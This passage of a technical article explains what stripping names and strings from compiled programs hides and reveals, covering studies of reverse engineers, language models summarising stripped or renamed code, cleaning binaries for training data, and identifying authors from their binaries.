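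Graphics programs can break in a similar way. Many of them store shaders, small programs for the graphics processor, as source code in string literals, and the graphics driver compiles them while the program runs. In the graphics system OpenGL, the main program looks up a shader's settings by name, for example "alarmColour". If a tool renames the setting only in the shader, the lookup returns −1. OpenGL ignores values set at position −1, so the program draws the alarm in the wrong colour without reporting an error. Vulkan, a newer graphics system, uses shaders that the developer has already compiled and identifies most settings by number, so a developer can delete their names.

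Embedded code can also contain comments. The C compiler discards the comments in Maria's C code, but it stores an embedded script, query or shader as text, including any comments. She can safely remove these comments with a tool that parses the embedded language. For JavaScript, such tools are called minifiers, and they also shorten the names of local variables. They leave names such as `document.title` unchanged because the browser defines them.

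### Programs about language

Some programs use words as data. A spelling checker, for example, contains a list of correct words. If a developer deletes the list, the program marks every word as wrong. If she replaces the words with placeholders, it accepts "T1" and rejects "thermometer". Renaming can't help, because everyone who writes in the language would have to use the new names too.

The developer could hide the words by storing a hash of each one. To check a word, the program would hash it and search for the result. With 100,000 words and 32-bit hashes, a misspelling has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of matching a stored hash.

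A program that stores its word list only as hashes could still suggest spelling corrections. Suppose a user types "celcius". The program can delete any of the 7 letters, swap any of the 6 neighbouring pairs, replace a letter in 175 ways or insert one in 208 ways. It then hashes these 396 candidates and finds that "celsius" matches a stored hash. The file no longer contains the words as text, but it keeps nearly all the information about the language, and anyone can recover the word list by hashing an ordinary dictionary and comparing the results.

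A web browser needs a table of character names. The HTML standard, which defines the language of web pages, lists 2,231 of them, including `&eacute;` for é and `&copy;` for ©. Without the table, a French page that uses these names would show "caf&eacute;" instead of "café". Existing pages use the names, so the browser's developer cannot change them.

Time-zone data mixes labels with rules. On Linux, a program normally finds the rules for Spain in a file called `Europe/Madrid`. If the program asks for a name that does not exist, the GNU C library uses universal time without reporting an error, so clocks in Madrid are one or two hours slow. The file itself ends with this text:

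```
CET-1CEST,M3.5.0,M10.5.0/3
```

In the time zone rule "CET-1CEST,M3.5.0,M10.5.0/3", only the abbreviations "CET" and "CEST" are there for people to read. The "-1" means that standard time is one hour ahead of universal time, because the rule reverses the usual sign. "M3.5.0" starts summer time on the last Sunday in March, and "M10.5.0/3" ends it at three o'clock on the last Sunday in October. A tool that overwrote the whole rule as unimportant text could make times on later dates wrong by an hour for seven months of each year.

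Locale data describes how a language or country writes dates and numbers and sorts lists. Programs print the names of months as interface text, but a program may also use them to read a date such as "3 May 2026" from a file. It would reject that date if "May" had been replaced with a placeholder such as "T5". A program that only prints month names would still work with placeholders, though its users couldn't read the dates.

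### A program with almost no text

A program can run with hardly any text. In *A Whirlwind Tutorial on Creating Really Teensy ELF Executables for Linux*, Raiter (1999) made a program that does nothing but exit with code 42. He began with one line of C and removed everything that Linux did not need.

| Step | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| ordinary C program | 3,998 |
| stripped | 2,632 |
| rewritten in assembly language, with its own start-up code | 1,340 |
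| no C library | 372 |
| shorter instructions, linked directly | 368 |
| file headers written by hand | 91 |
| code and headers overlapping | 45 |

The 368-byte version contained only seven bytes of code. Part of the rest was the text "The Netwide Assembler 0.98", which his build tool had added. The standard tools always wrote a section list, so Raiter wrote the next version's headers himself. He then put the code in header fields that Linux ignored and made the two headers share bytes. His final listing produces these 45 bytes:

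```
7f 45 4c 46 01 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 10 00 00
02 00 03 00 2d 00 00 00 20 10 00 00 04 00 00 00
b3 2a 31 c0 40 cd 80 00 34 00 20 00 01
```

The code starts on the third line. The byte `2a` is the number 42, and `cd 80` makes Linux system call 1, which ends the program. The longest readable text in the file is "ELF", in the second to fourth bytes. `strings` prints nothing, because by default it skips text shorter than four characters.

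Linux checks for the letters "ELF" near the start of a program to recognise the file format, and would refuse to run the program if they were changed to "AAA". Uchytil, in *Inside and Outside a 57-Byte x86-64 Linux ELF*, found that this is still the first check in the ELF loader of Linux 6.12. His 57-byte file passes the loader's checks but crashes at once because it contains no code to run. He got a slightly larger file to do something by storing instructions in the file's name, which moves information out of the file instead of removing it.

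Raiter's result does not extend to ordinary programs, because his program does nothing that requires text. It reads no input, opens no files, uses no libraries and prints no messages. His method also depends on details that Linux does not guarantee, and later versions of Linux rejected some of his files until he changed them.

Maria's thermometer program, written the same way, could make system calls by number and calculate the digits of the temperature without "%d". It would still need "/dev/sensor0" to open the thermometer, unless she started it with `./sensor < /dev/sensor0`, which makes the shell open the device and pass it to the program. The binary would then not contain the path, but someone would have to type it or save it in a script.

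### Notices that a licence requires

Some text has no effect on the program but has to accompany it for legal reasons. Most programs include code by other people, whose licences allow copying only under certain conditions, such as including a copyright notice. A developer can often remove the notice from the binary if she supplies it in a separate file.

| Licence | What must accompany a binary | Is a separate file enough? |
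|---|---|---|
| MIT | the copyright notice and the licence text | usually; the licence does not specify a place |
| BSD (two or three clauses) | the copyright notice, conditions and disclaimer | yes, in the documentation or other accompanying materials |
| Apache 2.0 | the licence, and the relevant credits from the library's `NOTICE` file if it has one | yes |
| GPL 3 | the licence, existing notices and access to the source code | not for notices that the program must display |
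| zlib, Boost | nothing, if she distributes only compiled code | not needed |

The MIT licence requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software and makes no exception for compiled code. Developers commonly meet this condition by including the notice in a text file alongside the program. The file has to accompany every copy, so putting it only on a website would be risky.

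Apache 2.0 allows the credits to appear in a `NOTICE` file, in documentation or source code that comes with the program, or on a screen where the program normally shows such notices. If Maria chose the screen and later removes its text, she has to put the credits in one of the other places.

Version 3 of the GPL requires a modified program with an interactive interface to display a copyright notice, a statement that there is no warranty, and information about the licence. Interfaces that did not display these notices in the original program are exempt. Replacing all interface text with placeholders could therefore breach the licence, even if the full text is in a file next to the program.

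Static linking, which copies parts of a library into a program, can add licence conditions. The GNU C library uses a related licence, the LGPL 2.1. If Maria links to it statically, she must state prominently that her program uses the library and include the licence. She can do both in a separate file, but if her program displays copyright notices, it must also display the library's. Unless she releases her source code, she must normally provide object files so that users can link the program with a changed version of the library. She can't strip those files completely, because linking uses some of their symbol names.

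Some notices inside binaries are not legally required. The compression library zlib puts a line naming its authors into programs that include it. In a source code comment, they ask developers to keep this line if they can't credit the library in their documentation. This is only a request, because the zlib licence requires its notice to be kept only in source code.

In addition to any licence terms, section 1202 of US copyright law forbids anyone to intentionally remove copyright information without permission if they know, or have reason to know, that this will enable or conceal infringement. The protected information includes the title, the author's name and the terms of use. Before deleting such text from someone else's binary, a developer should save a copy with the name of the file it came from.

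## How well people and models understand a program without its text

Suppose Maria strips her program and replaces its messages, and it still loads and behaves as before. The third test is whether a reader can still tell what the program does. A person or a language model often can from the remaining code, but it takes longer and the answer is less certain.

### Where reverse engineers start

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 16 reverse engineers. Each engineer chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis while an interviewer asked about their decisions. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, but the original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

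The researchers divided the work into three phases:

1. **Overview.** The engineer forms a broad idea of what the program does and which parts deserve attention.
2. **Sub-component scanning.** The engineer looks through those parts, such as individual functions, for clues.
3. **Focused experimentation.** The engineer tests a specific guess, usually by running the program or reading a piece of code closely.

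The answers raise new questions, so engineers go back and forth between scanning and experimenting until they have what they need.

The researchers call a recognisable pattern a "beacon" if it lets an engineer guess what code does without reading every line. Strings, library calls and constants can all be beacons. For example, a call that requests a secure random number, followed by several bit shifts, suggests encryption. A call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, suggests a possible security flaw. The engineer would then check whether a user can supply text too long for the program to copy safely.

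Interviews with 16 people show what strings are useful for, but not how much time they save on average. An engineer who wants to know how Maria's program handles a missing thermometer can search for "cannot open" and go straight to the code that prints it. Without that message, the engineer has to find the call to `fopen` and follow what happens when it fails. In a program with thousands of functions, finding the right call may take much longer than understanding it.

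### One function with and without its names

Engineers often read a binary through a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into approximate C. If a function or variable has no name, the decompiler makes up a placeholder. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, would show Maria's conversion function roughly like this after stripping:

```c
int FUN_00101169(int param_1)
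{
    return (param_1 * 9) / 5 + 32;
}
```

The placeholder contains only the function's address, but the numbers 9, 5 and 32 still identify the conversion.

Other functions contain no such clue. *How Far Have We Gone in Binary Code Understanding* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that encrypts or decrypts data with AES. The first two lines below show its main step with names, and the last two show it after stripping. The dots replace five arguments that are the same in both calls.

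```c
if (enc) CRYPTO_cbc128_encrypt(..., AES_encrypt);
else     CRYPTO_cbc128_decrypt(..., AES_decrypt);

if (a6)  sub_1B6E10(..., sub_0BA6E0);
else     sub_1B6F50(..., sub_0BAAA0);
```

A reader can tell from the stripped version that the sixth argument chooses between two functions and that each receives the address of another function. Nothing in it suggests encryption, so the reader has to look inside the functions it refers to to discover that. Many AES programs contain a 256-byte table that begins 63, 7c, 77, 7b in hexadecimal, and someone who recognises the table can infer this function's purpose.

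Maria's `main` contains several kinds of clue, so a reader loses information gradually as she removes more text.

| What Maria has removed | What a reader can still learn from `main` and the function it calls |
|---|---|
| her own function names | the program opens `/dev/sensor0`, reads one byte, converts it to Fahrenheit and prints it |
| the wording of messages too | the same, except for what the messages say |
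| library names too, by static linking and stripping | unnamed functions receive a device path and a number; the arithmetic converts a temperature |
| the path too, by letting the shell open the device | the arithmetic converts a temperature |

The third row applies to a reader who does not recognise the copied library code. Tools can often identify it by comparing it with known versions of the C library.

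Reading a compiled program is slow even with a decompiler. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines.

### Replacing names in source code

The effect of names is easier to measure in source code, because a researcher can rename everything consistently and check that nothing else has changed. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same functions with their original names, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and with misleading names taken from unrelated functions. In one task, the models had to decide whether a short description matched the code. Half the descriptions matched, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

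| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

Placeholders reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and misleading names by 17 to 23. In a second task, the model had to choose between the correct description and the description of the function that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99 per cent of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but misleading names led it to choose the other function's description more often, reducing its accuracy to 76 per cent.

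Names mattered much less when the answer was in the surrounding code. The researchers selected 317 variables whose types a reader could work out from nearby operations and values, and asked three models to identify them. Replacing a variable's name changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. When completing unfinished functions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

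Descriptive names help when comparing code with a description, so part of the loss in the first task comes from removing useful evidence. Shen and colleagues found stronger evidence that models rely too much on names when misleading names changed the models' answers even though the code contradicted those names. The malware writers Sanmillan describes exploit the same weakness in people by swapping function names to confuse analysts.

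These results may not apply to binaries. The models are several generations old, and the code still had its original layout, library names and string literals. Compilation also discards or rearranges things that a reader of source code can use, such as the division into small functions. However, a model reading a stripped binary has no misleading names to follow unless someone adds them.

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also studied source code, testing 18 models on finding security flaws in C and C++ functions. The tests included "abstracted" code, in which general placeholders replace specific wording. Most models handled this code to some extent, and the researchers concluded that the models did not rely on words alone. But they also list abstraction among the changes that cause models difficulty.

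For a task like this, the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose a model flags 100 functions, of which 60 have flaws. After abstraction it flags 70, of which 50 have flaws. False alarms have fallen from 40 to 20, but the model misses ten more flawed functions. A developer with little time might prefer the second result, but someone checking hospital software probably would not.

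### Models that read whole stripped programs

In *Binary Code Summarization* (2023), Jin, Larson and colleagues presented BinSum, a collection of more than 557,000 compiled functions for testing how well ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models describe them.

In *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries*, Al-Kaswan, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained a model to describe decompiled functions and examined 25 of its best results. For all 25, the training data contained a function with a similar description. The decompiled code of the two functions differed considerably, so the researchers' removal of duplicates had not caught them. The model may have learned to recognise those kinds of function, so its high scores are weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

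In *BinXSight*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whole programs. They collected 110 stripped binaries from 92 projects, including 19 pieces of malware. The programs had between 31 and 59,173 functions. Their system decompiles a program, groups related functions, and uses GPT-5.4 to describe the most important groups and then combine the descriptions into one summary.

The system also compares each function in the binary with 57 million functions from public source code and, if one is similar enough, gives the model that function's name as a hint. It finds a hint for about 30 per cent of the functions in an average program.

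The researchers used another model to score how close each summary was in meaning to a reference description. They used GPT-5.4 to draft the references from the projects' documentation and source comments, or from threat reports for some malware, and three experts corrected the drafts.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| groups of functions, with suggested names | 0.614 |
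| groups of functions, without suggested names | 0.581 |
| decompiled functions without grouping | 0.498 |
| only a list of names guessed by another tool | 0.467 |

Removing the suggested names lowered the score by only 0.033, so the model got most of its information elsewhere. Grouping related functions made a bigger difference. For example, when the model described functions one at a time, it misidentified the decryption function in a tool for ransomware victims as an encryption function. It described the function correctly when it was given the surrounding code.

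Changing the code's structure also lowered the score. It fell from 0.617 to 0.564 when the researchers used a tool on 40 of the projects to hide the normal order of operations behind a complicated set of switches. This drop was larger than the one from removing the suggested names, although the two tests used different sets of programs.

A similarity of 0.581 is hard to interpret without the score that a description of the wrong program would get, and it does not mean that 58 per cent of a summary was correct. The experts' opinions are easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues asked 27 people with reverse engineering experience to analyse binaries and then rate two summaries of each. On five questions about quality, the new system's average ratings were between 7.05 and 8.00 out of 10, compared with 3.95 to 4.49 for the best of the older methods on each program.

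GPT-5.4 helped write the references, so it might have an advantage in matching their style. That explanation for the result is less likely because Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same, 0.613. It is harder to rule out that the models recognised programs they had seen in training, since the collection includes curl, SQLite and OpenSSL, whose source code is public.

### The missing experiment on strings

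Liu and colleagues removed symbols but left string literals in place, including help text, which often states a program's name and purpose. Their results therefore show how well models read a program without most of its names, but not how well they would read it without its messages.

In their work on malware families, Chen and colleagues used strings to classify programs. Strings clearly contain useful information, but this doesn't tell us how much a reader loses without them, because the code may contain the same information.

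To measure the effects of names and diagnostic messages separately, a researcher could prepare four copies of each program: the original, one without names, one without messages, and one without either. Comparing all four would show whether messages matter more when names are missing. An engineer may learn little from the message "sensor unplugged" in a function named `read_temperature`, but may understand the whole function from that message if the name has been replaced with `FUN_00101169`.

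### Scrambling the placeholders

In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) asked where a model gets names when the binary contains none. He used 25 textbook functions, such as one that counts vowels, and 20 new ones. He wrote the new ones after finalising his analysis plan and did not publish them until the study appeared, so no model could have memorised them from its training data.

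Asjad compiled each function, stripped it and decompiled it with Ghidra. He asked Claude Sonnet 5 to replace Ghidra's placeholder names with descriptive ones, restore types and add comments. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the usefulness of both versions of the textbook functions from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.46 for Ghidra's output to 4.89 for the rewritten code.

On 20 pairs, a human volunteer's average rating rose only from 3.00 to 4.25, while the model's rose from 1.30 to 4.75. Their ratings differed most for Ghidra's output. The volunteer had no reverse engineering experience, so neither set of ratings reliably measures how much the rewriting would help an expert.

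Code can look useful even when its names are wrong, so Asjad also scored how close the model's names were in meaning to the originals. Because unrelated names do not score zero, he calculated a chance level by comparing the model's names with the true names from other functions. He repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Functions | Model | Score | Chance level | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
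| Textbook | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.367 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Textbook | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.392 | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| New | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.309 | 0.237 | 0.072 |
| New | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.328 | 0.223 | 0.105 |

Acceptable synonyms, such as `counter` for `count`, scored about 0.43. On the new functions, Sonnet 5's score was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to an acceptable synonym. Both models recovered some information about functions they had never seen, but far less than the readability ratings might suggest.

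Asjad then damaged the input. He replaced each occurrence of a placeholder with another one chosen at random, so that the same variable had different names in different places. If Maria wrote a function that averages her readings, the first version below is roughly what a decompiler would show, and the second is what scrambling might produce:

```c
iVar1 = 0;
for (iVar2 = 0; iVar2 < param_2; iVar2 = iVar2 + 1)
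    iVar1 = iVar1 + param_1[iVar2];
return iVar1 / param_2;

param_2 = 0;
for (iVar1 = 0; param_1 < iVar1; iVar2 = param_2 + 1)
    param_1 = iVar2 + iVar1[param_2];
return param_2 / iVar1;
```

The second version makes no sense as a program, because a reader can't follow any value from one line to the next. Yet the names that the model produced were about as good as before. For the vowel-counting function, they were almost identical:

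| Original name | Model's name from normal input | Model's name from scrambled input |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | `str_ptr` | `str` |
| `count` | `vowelCount` | `vowel_count` |
| `i` | `index` | `index` |
| `c` | `currentChar` | `current_char` |

Across all 20 new functions, the estimated loss for Sonnet 5 was −0.001 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.030). Asjad found no detectable effect in any of 12 comparisons across the two models, the two groups of functions and different kinds of damage. The rewritten code also remained highly readable, so a reader would have had no warning that the input was nonsense.

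Scrambling changed only the placeholders, so the models may still have used the program's operations, loops, function calls and literal values to choose names. In the scrambled average above, a reader can still see a loop that adds up items from a list and a division at the end, and might guess `sum` and `average`. A function that counts vowels still has to test for particular letters after scrambling. Asjad acknowledges this possibility but did not test it, which would require changing the operations while keeping the placeholders intact.

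The experiment could also have missed a real loss. The confidence interval allows a loss of 0.030, about two-fifths of Sonnet 5's gain on the new functions. Because repeating the experiment with identical input gave less precise results, Asjad claims only that he would have detected an effect of 0.056 or more, which is over three-quarters of that gain.

The functions were also very short, and the new ones averaged 9 lines. In a longer function with several similar loops, the links between variables might matter more, because the operations alone would not show which total belongs to which list. He used one compiler and one decompiler, and wrote the new functions himself, knowing what he hoped to find.

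Asjad's result is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that names matter, because the two studies started with different kinds of names. Shen and colleagues replaced descriptive names, such as `celsius`, with placeholders, which removed clues about meaning. Asjad started with placeholders such as `iVar1`, which contain little information except hints about types, so changing one to `param_2` loses little meaning.

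### Names that the binary does not contain

If a model names a function in a stripped program `convert_temperature`, that name did not come from the file. The model may have inferred it from the code or remembered it from similar code, and it may be wrong. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a function that removes entries from a data structure called `Table`. An earlier model rewrote the decompiled code and named the structure `_glist` and two of its fields `gl_next` and `gl_name`. Neither the original source nor the decompiled code contains these names, though they look like ones a programmer chose.

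A good guess at a function's name can help in understanding the rest of the program. In one of Liu and colleagues' programs, which runs a language model, the system suggested `softmaxTransformInplace` for a function originally called `softmax`, a calculation common in neural networks. GPT-5.4 described the code only as numerical computation without this hint, but identified it as possibly running a neural network when given the hint.

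A wrong guess can mislead later readers, as the false names did in Shen and colleagues' experiment. An analyst should therefore mark guessed names, for example with the prefix `guess_`, and keep the original placeholders. Otherwise a colleague might mistake a guess for a symbol that survived in the binary.

Removing a name from a file prevents anyone from reading it there, but they may still be able to infer its meaning from what the code does. For example, someone may work out that a number is an alarm limit because the code compares a value with it and then calls a function that plays a sound. But nobody could infer from the operations in Maria's program that its source was in `/home/maria/thermo`, or that she chose the word "ready" instead of "started".

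A reader can test a guess about what a function does by running it. If Maria's stripped function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, it should return 32 for 0 and 212 for 100, and it does. Its output would be the same whether she had called it `to_fahrenheit` or `convert`, so running it can't recover the name.

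## Cleaning binaries for use as training data and checking the result

A developer preparing compiled code as training data can remove more text than Maria can from a program she gives to users, as long as nobody has to run the cleaned code.

### Code to read and code to run

The developer first has to decide whether the training process will execute the code. If a model only reads it, the developer can delete or replace every name, path and message. Some training methods execute code, for example to check whether a program still passes its tests after the model has changed it. Maria's program would then have to keep its functional text and the names that the loader needs, and only the wording of its messages could be removed.

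The developer can get around this limit by keeping two copies. The model reads a cleaned copy, in which `puts` might become `F5`, and a separate system runs the original. When the model edits the cleaned copy, the system uses a private table to turn `F5` back into `puts` before it rebuilds the program. This works only with code that compiles, and decompiled code often doesn't.

The results of each run also need cleaning, because passing on the program's output, or a loader error such as "undefined symbol: qTts", would put words back into the training data. The system can return a number instead, such as the exit code or the number of passed tests.

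### What two datasets keep

*ComPile* (Grossman, Paehler and colleagues, 2023) presents a large collection of programs in LLVM's intermediate code, which a compiler produces between reading the source and generating machine code. The programs come from C, C++, Rust, Swift and Julia projects and take up about 2.8 TB as text.

The researchers left debug information in place where a project's build had produced it. They reasoned that anyone can easily strip it later, and that some models need to train on some of it to handle it. This is sensible for a general dataset, because users can't restore information that has been removed. A developer who wants little human wording has to strip the debug information, but that still leaves some names in the code. In the researchers' example of a function that adds two numbers, the C version labels its inputs `%0` and `%1`, but the Rust version keeps the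 programmer's names, `%a` and `%b`. Both versions keep the function's name, `sum`.

Removing names also affects the search for duplicates. Grossman and colleagues hashed each module's structure and deleted modules that matched. The hash includes the names of called functions, so two modules that differ only in those names count as different. Replacing the names with placeholders may make them identical, so the developer should search for duplicates again after cleaning. Some of the new matches will be false, because a function that calls `sin` and another that calls `cos` can look the same when both names have become `F1`.

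The model's vocabulary can also preserve names. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens (unrelated to the tokens that replace log messages), which come from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The researchers counted 1,355 billion tokens in the dataset with the vocabulary of the model Llama 2, but only 88 billion with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that they built from a sample of the dataset. They think the count fell mainly because long sequences of characters recur so often in this kind of code. Some of those sequences may be names, so the developer should build the vocabulary from cleaned data.

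The public version of ComPile contains only code under permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0. It includes the licence texts and a record of where the code came from, both of which can contain people's names. A developer can supply both in separate files, outside the training data.

In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and Jin (2026) wanted to measure how well models guess missing names and types. They compiled each program with and without debug information, decompiled the stripped version, and replaced its names with placeholders such as `FUNC1`, `VAR1` and `TYPE1`, but kept the strings. They stored the original names in a separate table for marking the models' answers.

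The researchers' example program asks for two whole numbers and prints the sum. In the cleaned version, `FUNC2` replaces `printf` and `FUNC3` replaces `scanf`, which reads input, but the strings "Enter two integers: " and "%d + %d = %d" remain. CodeLlama, a language model for code, recovered all the function names, probably with help from those strings. It suggested `num1` and `num2` for the variables `number1` and `number2`, and the researchers accepted these as correct.

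Won and colleagues also discarded very short functions, such as those with fewer than ten lines of decompiled code, because many of them only call a library or do something trivial. Their rule would discard `to_fahrenheit`.

### What placeholders lose and reveal

| Replacement | What it hides | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| one symbol for all strings | wording, length and repetition | where the program uses text |
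| a number, in order of first use in the file | wording and length | whether the same item recurs in that file |
| a number that is the same throughout the collection | wording and length | which programs share an item |
| a hash of the text | wording, unless someone guesses it | which programs share an item |
| one symbol for all numbers | constants and addresses | where the code uses a number |
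| a label for each address | the distance between items | which instruction refers to which item |

In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) replaced every hexadecimal number in their disassembled programs with the same symbol. They wanted to identify authors by style, and feared that their system would rely on a rare number that happened to occur in one person's work. In Maria's conversion function, this replacement would hide the 9, the 5 and the 32, so a model could detect that the function multiplies, divides and adds, but not that it converts a temperature.

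REBench numbers functions and variables consistently within a function, so the model's input still shows that the program calls `FUNC2` twice. But it gives each variable its own type number. All five types in the example are `int`, yet they become `TYPE1` to `TYPE5`, which hides the fact that they match.

Whether to give each library function the same number in every program is a separate decision. If `puts` is always `F5`, a model can learn how people use it from thousands of programs without seeing its name, instead of having to work out its purpose again in each program. Giving the programmers' own functions permanent numbers is riskier, because a helper function that one person copies into ten programs would then link all ten.

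### Cleaning Maria's program

For code that a model will only read, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Store the original file, its licence and its origin outside the training data.
2. Strip the symbols and debug information, and decompile only the code sections.
3. Replace every function, type, variable and string with a placeholder, numbered in order of first use in the file.
4. Replace the remaining addresses with labels, and delete any comments that the decompiler adds.
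5. Look for text inside numbers, such as the constant that spells "overheat", and replace those numbers.
6. Remove duplicates and audit the result.

Maria's program then looks roughly like this:

```c
T1 F1()
{
    T2 V1 = F2(S1, S2);
    if (V1 == 0) {
        F3(S3, S1);
        return 1;
    }
    T1 V2 = F4(V1);
    F5(S4);
    F3(S5, F6(V2));
    return 0;
}

T1 F6(T1 V3)
{
    return V3 * 9 / 5 + 32;
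}
```

None of the words Maria chose are left, but the repetition is informative. The program passes `S1` to `F2` and, if the result is zero, passes `S1` to `F3` as well. C programs commonly do this when they try to open a file and, if that fails, report its name. `F3` takes a string as its second argument in one call and a number in the other, as `printf` can. The developer can hide the temperature formula only by removing part of what the program does.

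A developer can easily reveal the lengths of strings by accident, for example by replacing the text but keeping the addresses. Maria's five strings start at positions 0, 13, 15, 30 and 36, and each ends with a zero byte. The gaps are 13, 2, 15 and 6, so the first four strings are 12, 1, 14 and 5 characters long. If each length could be anything from 1 to 30, there would be 30⁴ = 810,000 possible combinations. Someone with a large collection of public programs could search it for one with the same list of lengths, and a program with hundreds of strings would probably have a unique list.

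### Identifying authors from compiled code

Code can also reveal who wrote it through the programmer's habits, such as a preference for one kind of loop. This matters to programmers who want to remain anonymous, and to anyone who wants training data with little information about people. Researchers measure how much a binary reveals about its author by training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to identify the author.

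Caliskan and colleagues used solutions from Google Code Jam, a competition in which everyone works on the same tasks. They took nine C++ programs from each of 100 programmers and compiled them all with the same settings. They trained the classifier on eight tasks and tested it on the ninth, repeating this with each task as the test. Recognising the task couldn't help the classifier, because every programmer had solved it.

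The researchers turned each binary into readable form with two disassemblers, the simple ndisasm and the more capable radare2, and the Hex-Rays decompiler. They extracted about 705,000 features from the output, such as particular words or sequences of instructions, and kept the 53 that best distinguished the authors. Their classifier consisted of 500 decision trees that each voted for an author.

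| Binaries | Programmers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 100 | 96% |
| ordinary | 600 | 83% |
| compiled with strong optimisation | 100 | 89% |
| processed by a tool that disguises the code | 100 | 88% |
| stripped | 100 | 72% |
| object files from GitHub projects | 50 | 65% |

Guessing among 100 programmers would be right 1 per cent of the time, while the classifier was right 65 per cent of the time even with only one training program per person. The paper reports that stripping reduced accuracy by 24 percentage points, and Caliskan (2018) gives the resulting accuracy as 72 per cent in the slides for a talk on the study.

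That figure might underestimate how well a classifier can do on stripped binaries. The researchers acknowledge that they selected their features while the symbols were still present, and that selecting them again after stripping might improve the results.

The stripped binaries still contained text. Stripping leaves the dynamic symbol table and the strings that the code refers to, and radare2 reads both. For example, a program shown in Caliskan's slides opens a file called "D-small-attempt0.in".

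### File names mistaken for style

*Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with the published code. For privacy reasons, the original researchers had not shared their data, so the new team selected other Code Jam programs by the same criteria.

| Binaries | Caliskan and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, 20 authors | 99% | 82% |
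| ordinary, 100 authors | 96% | 63% |
| stripped | 72% (100 authors) | 58% (20 authors) |

The choice of programs may explain part of the difference. Across five random groups of 20 authors, the new team's accuracy ranged from 70 to 89 per cent. The method also differed slightly, because the published code contained only one of the two original steps for selecting features, and the team kept 200 features because 53 gave poor results.

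Ali and colleagues then examined the features that mattered most for ten of the authors. They noticed instructions that ordinary programs rarely use, such as `arpl`, `insb` and `outsd`, and traced them to the symbol table. ndisasm doesn't parse file formats and decodes every byte of a binary as code. It had therefore decoded text in the symbol table as instructions, the reverse of the gzip example, in which `strings` reported machine code as text. On 32-bit Intel processors, the byte for the letter l is also the instruction `insb`, the byte for o is `outsd`, and the byte for c begins `arpl`.

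Of the 33 leading features from ndisasm, 29 came from parts of the file that contain no code. Some of the 29 belong to more than one of these groups:

| Origin | Features |
|---|---|
| various symbol names | 13 |
| source file names | 6 |
| bytes that spell no letters or digits, such as file offsets | 6 |
| function names, such as `freopen` | 4 |
| strings that an author used repeatedly, such as "0.out" | 2 |

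One source file was called "58808576_timics23.cpp", which combines the task number with the author's user name. The compiler had copied this file name into the static symbol table, as it does with `sensor.c` in Maria's program. The data therefore identified the author, whom the classifier was supposed to recognize from style.

When the team limited ndisasm to the code section, accuracy for 20 authors fell from 82 to 68 per cent. For optimised programs, it fell from about 80 per cent to between 54 and 57 per cent. Optimisation had hardly affected accuracy before this change. That fits the explanation that names and messages had contributed to the earlier accuracy, because optimisation rewrites the code but leaves most of this text alone.

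The 68 per cent was still obtained with text present, because the programs in that test had all their symbols and the limit applied only to ndisasm. radare2 adds the names of called functions to its output as comments, and the decompiler prints them too. Several leading features from these two tools reflected the use of `scanf`. Text was also present in the test that gave 58 per cent for stripped programs, where ndisasm still decoded string literals and library names as instructions.

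### An experiment without any text

Neither study removed all the text from its programs. A researcher could do this by giving every source file the same name before compiling it and then preparing five versions of each program:

| Version | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | everything |
| 2 | everything except names |
| 3 | everything except strings |
| 4 | code with placeholders for all names and strings |
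| 5 | only the names and strings |

All the analysis tools should receive the same cleaned file, so that one can't recover text hidden from another. The researcher should select features and train the classifier from scratch for each version. As a control, they can randomly assign the authors' names to the programs. With 20 authors, accuracy should fall to about 5 per cent. A much higher figure would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

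If accuracy on version 4 also falls to 5 per cent, the classifier's success with the other versions depended on text. If it stays at 40 per cent, the classifier can identify many of the authors from the code itself, and removing more text would not help. With 20 authors and nine programs each, the classifier makes 180 predictions, so the margin of error around 40 per cent is about 7 percentage points. Results varied widely between the replication's groups, which suggests that the real uncertainty is larger, so the researcher should use many groups of authors.

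Version 4 needs two variants because some coding habits involve which library functions an author chooses. In one, `scanf` has the same number in every program, so the classifier can still learn that an author prefers it to C++'s own way of reading input. In the other, the numbering restarts in each file, which makes this preference harder to detect.

### Why no method can guarantee anonymity

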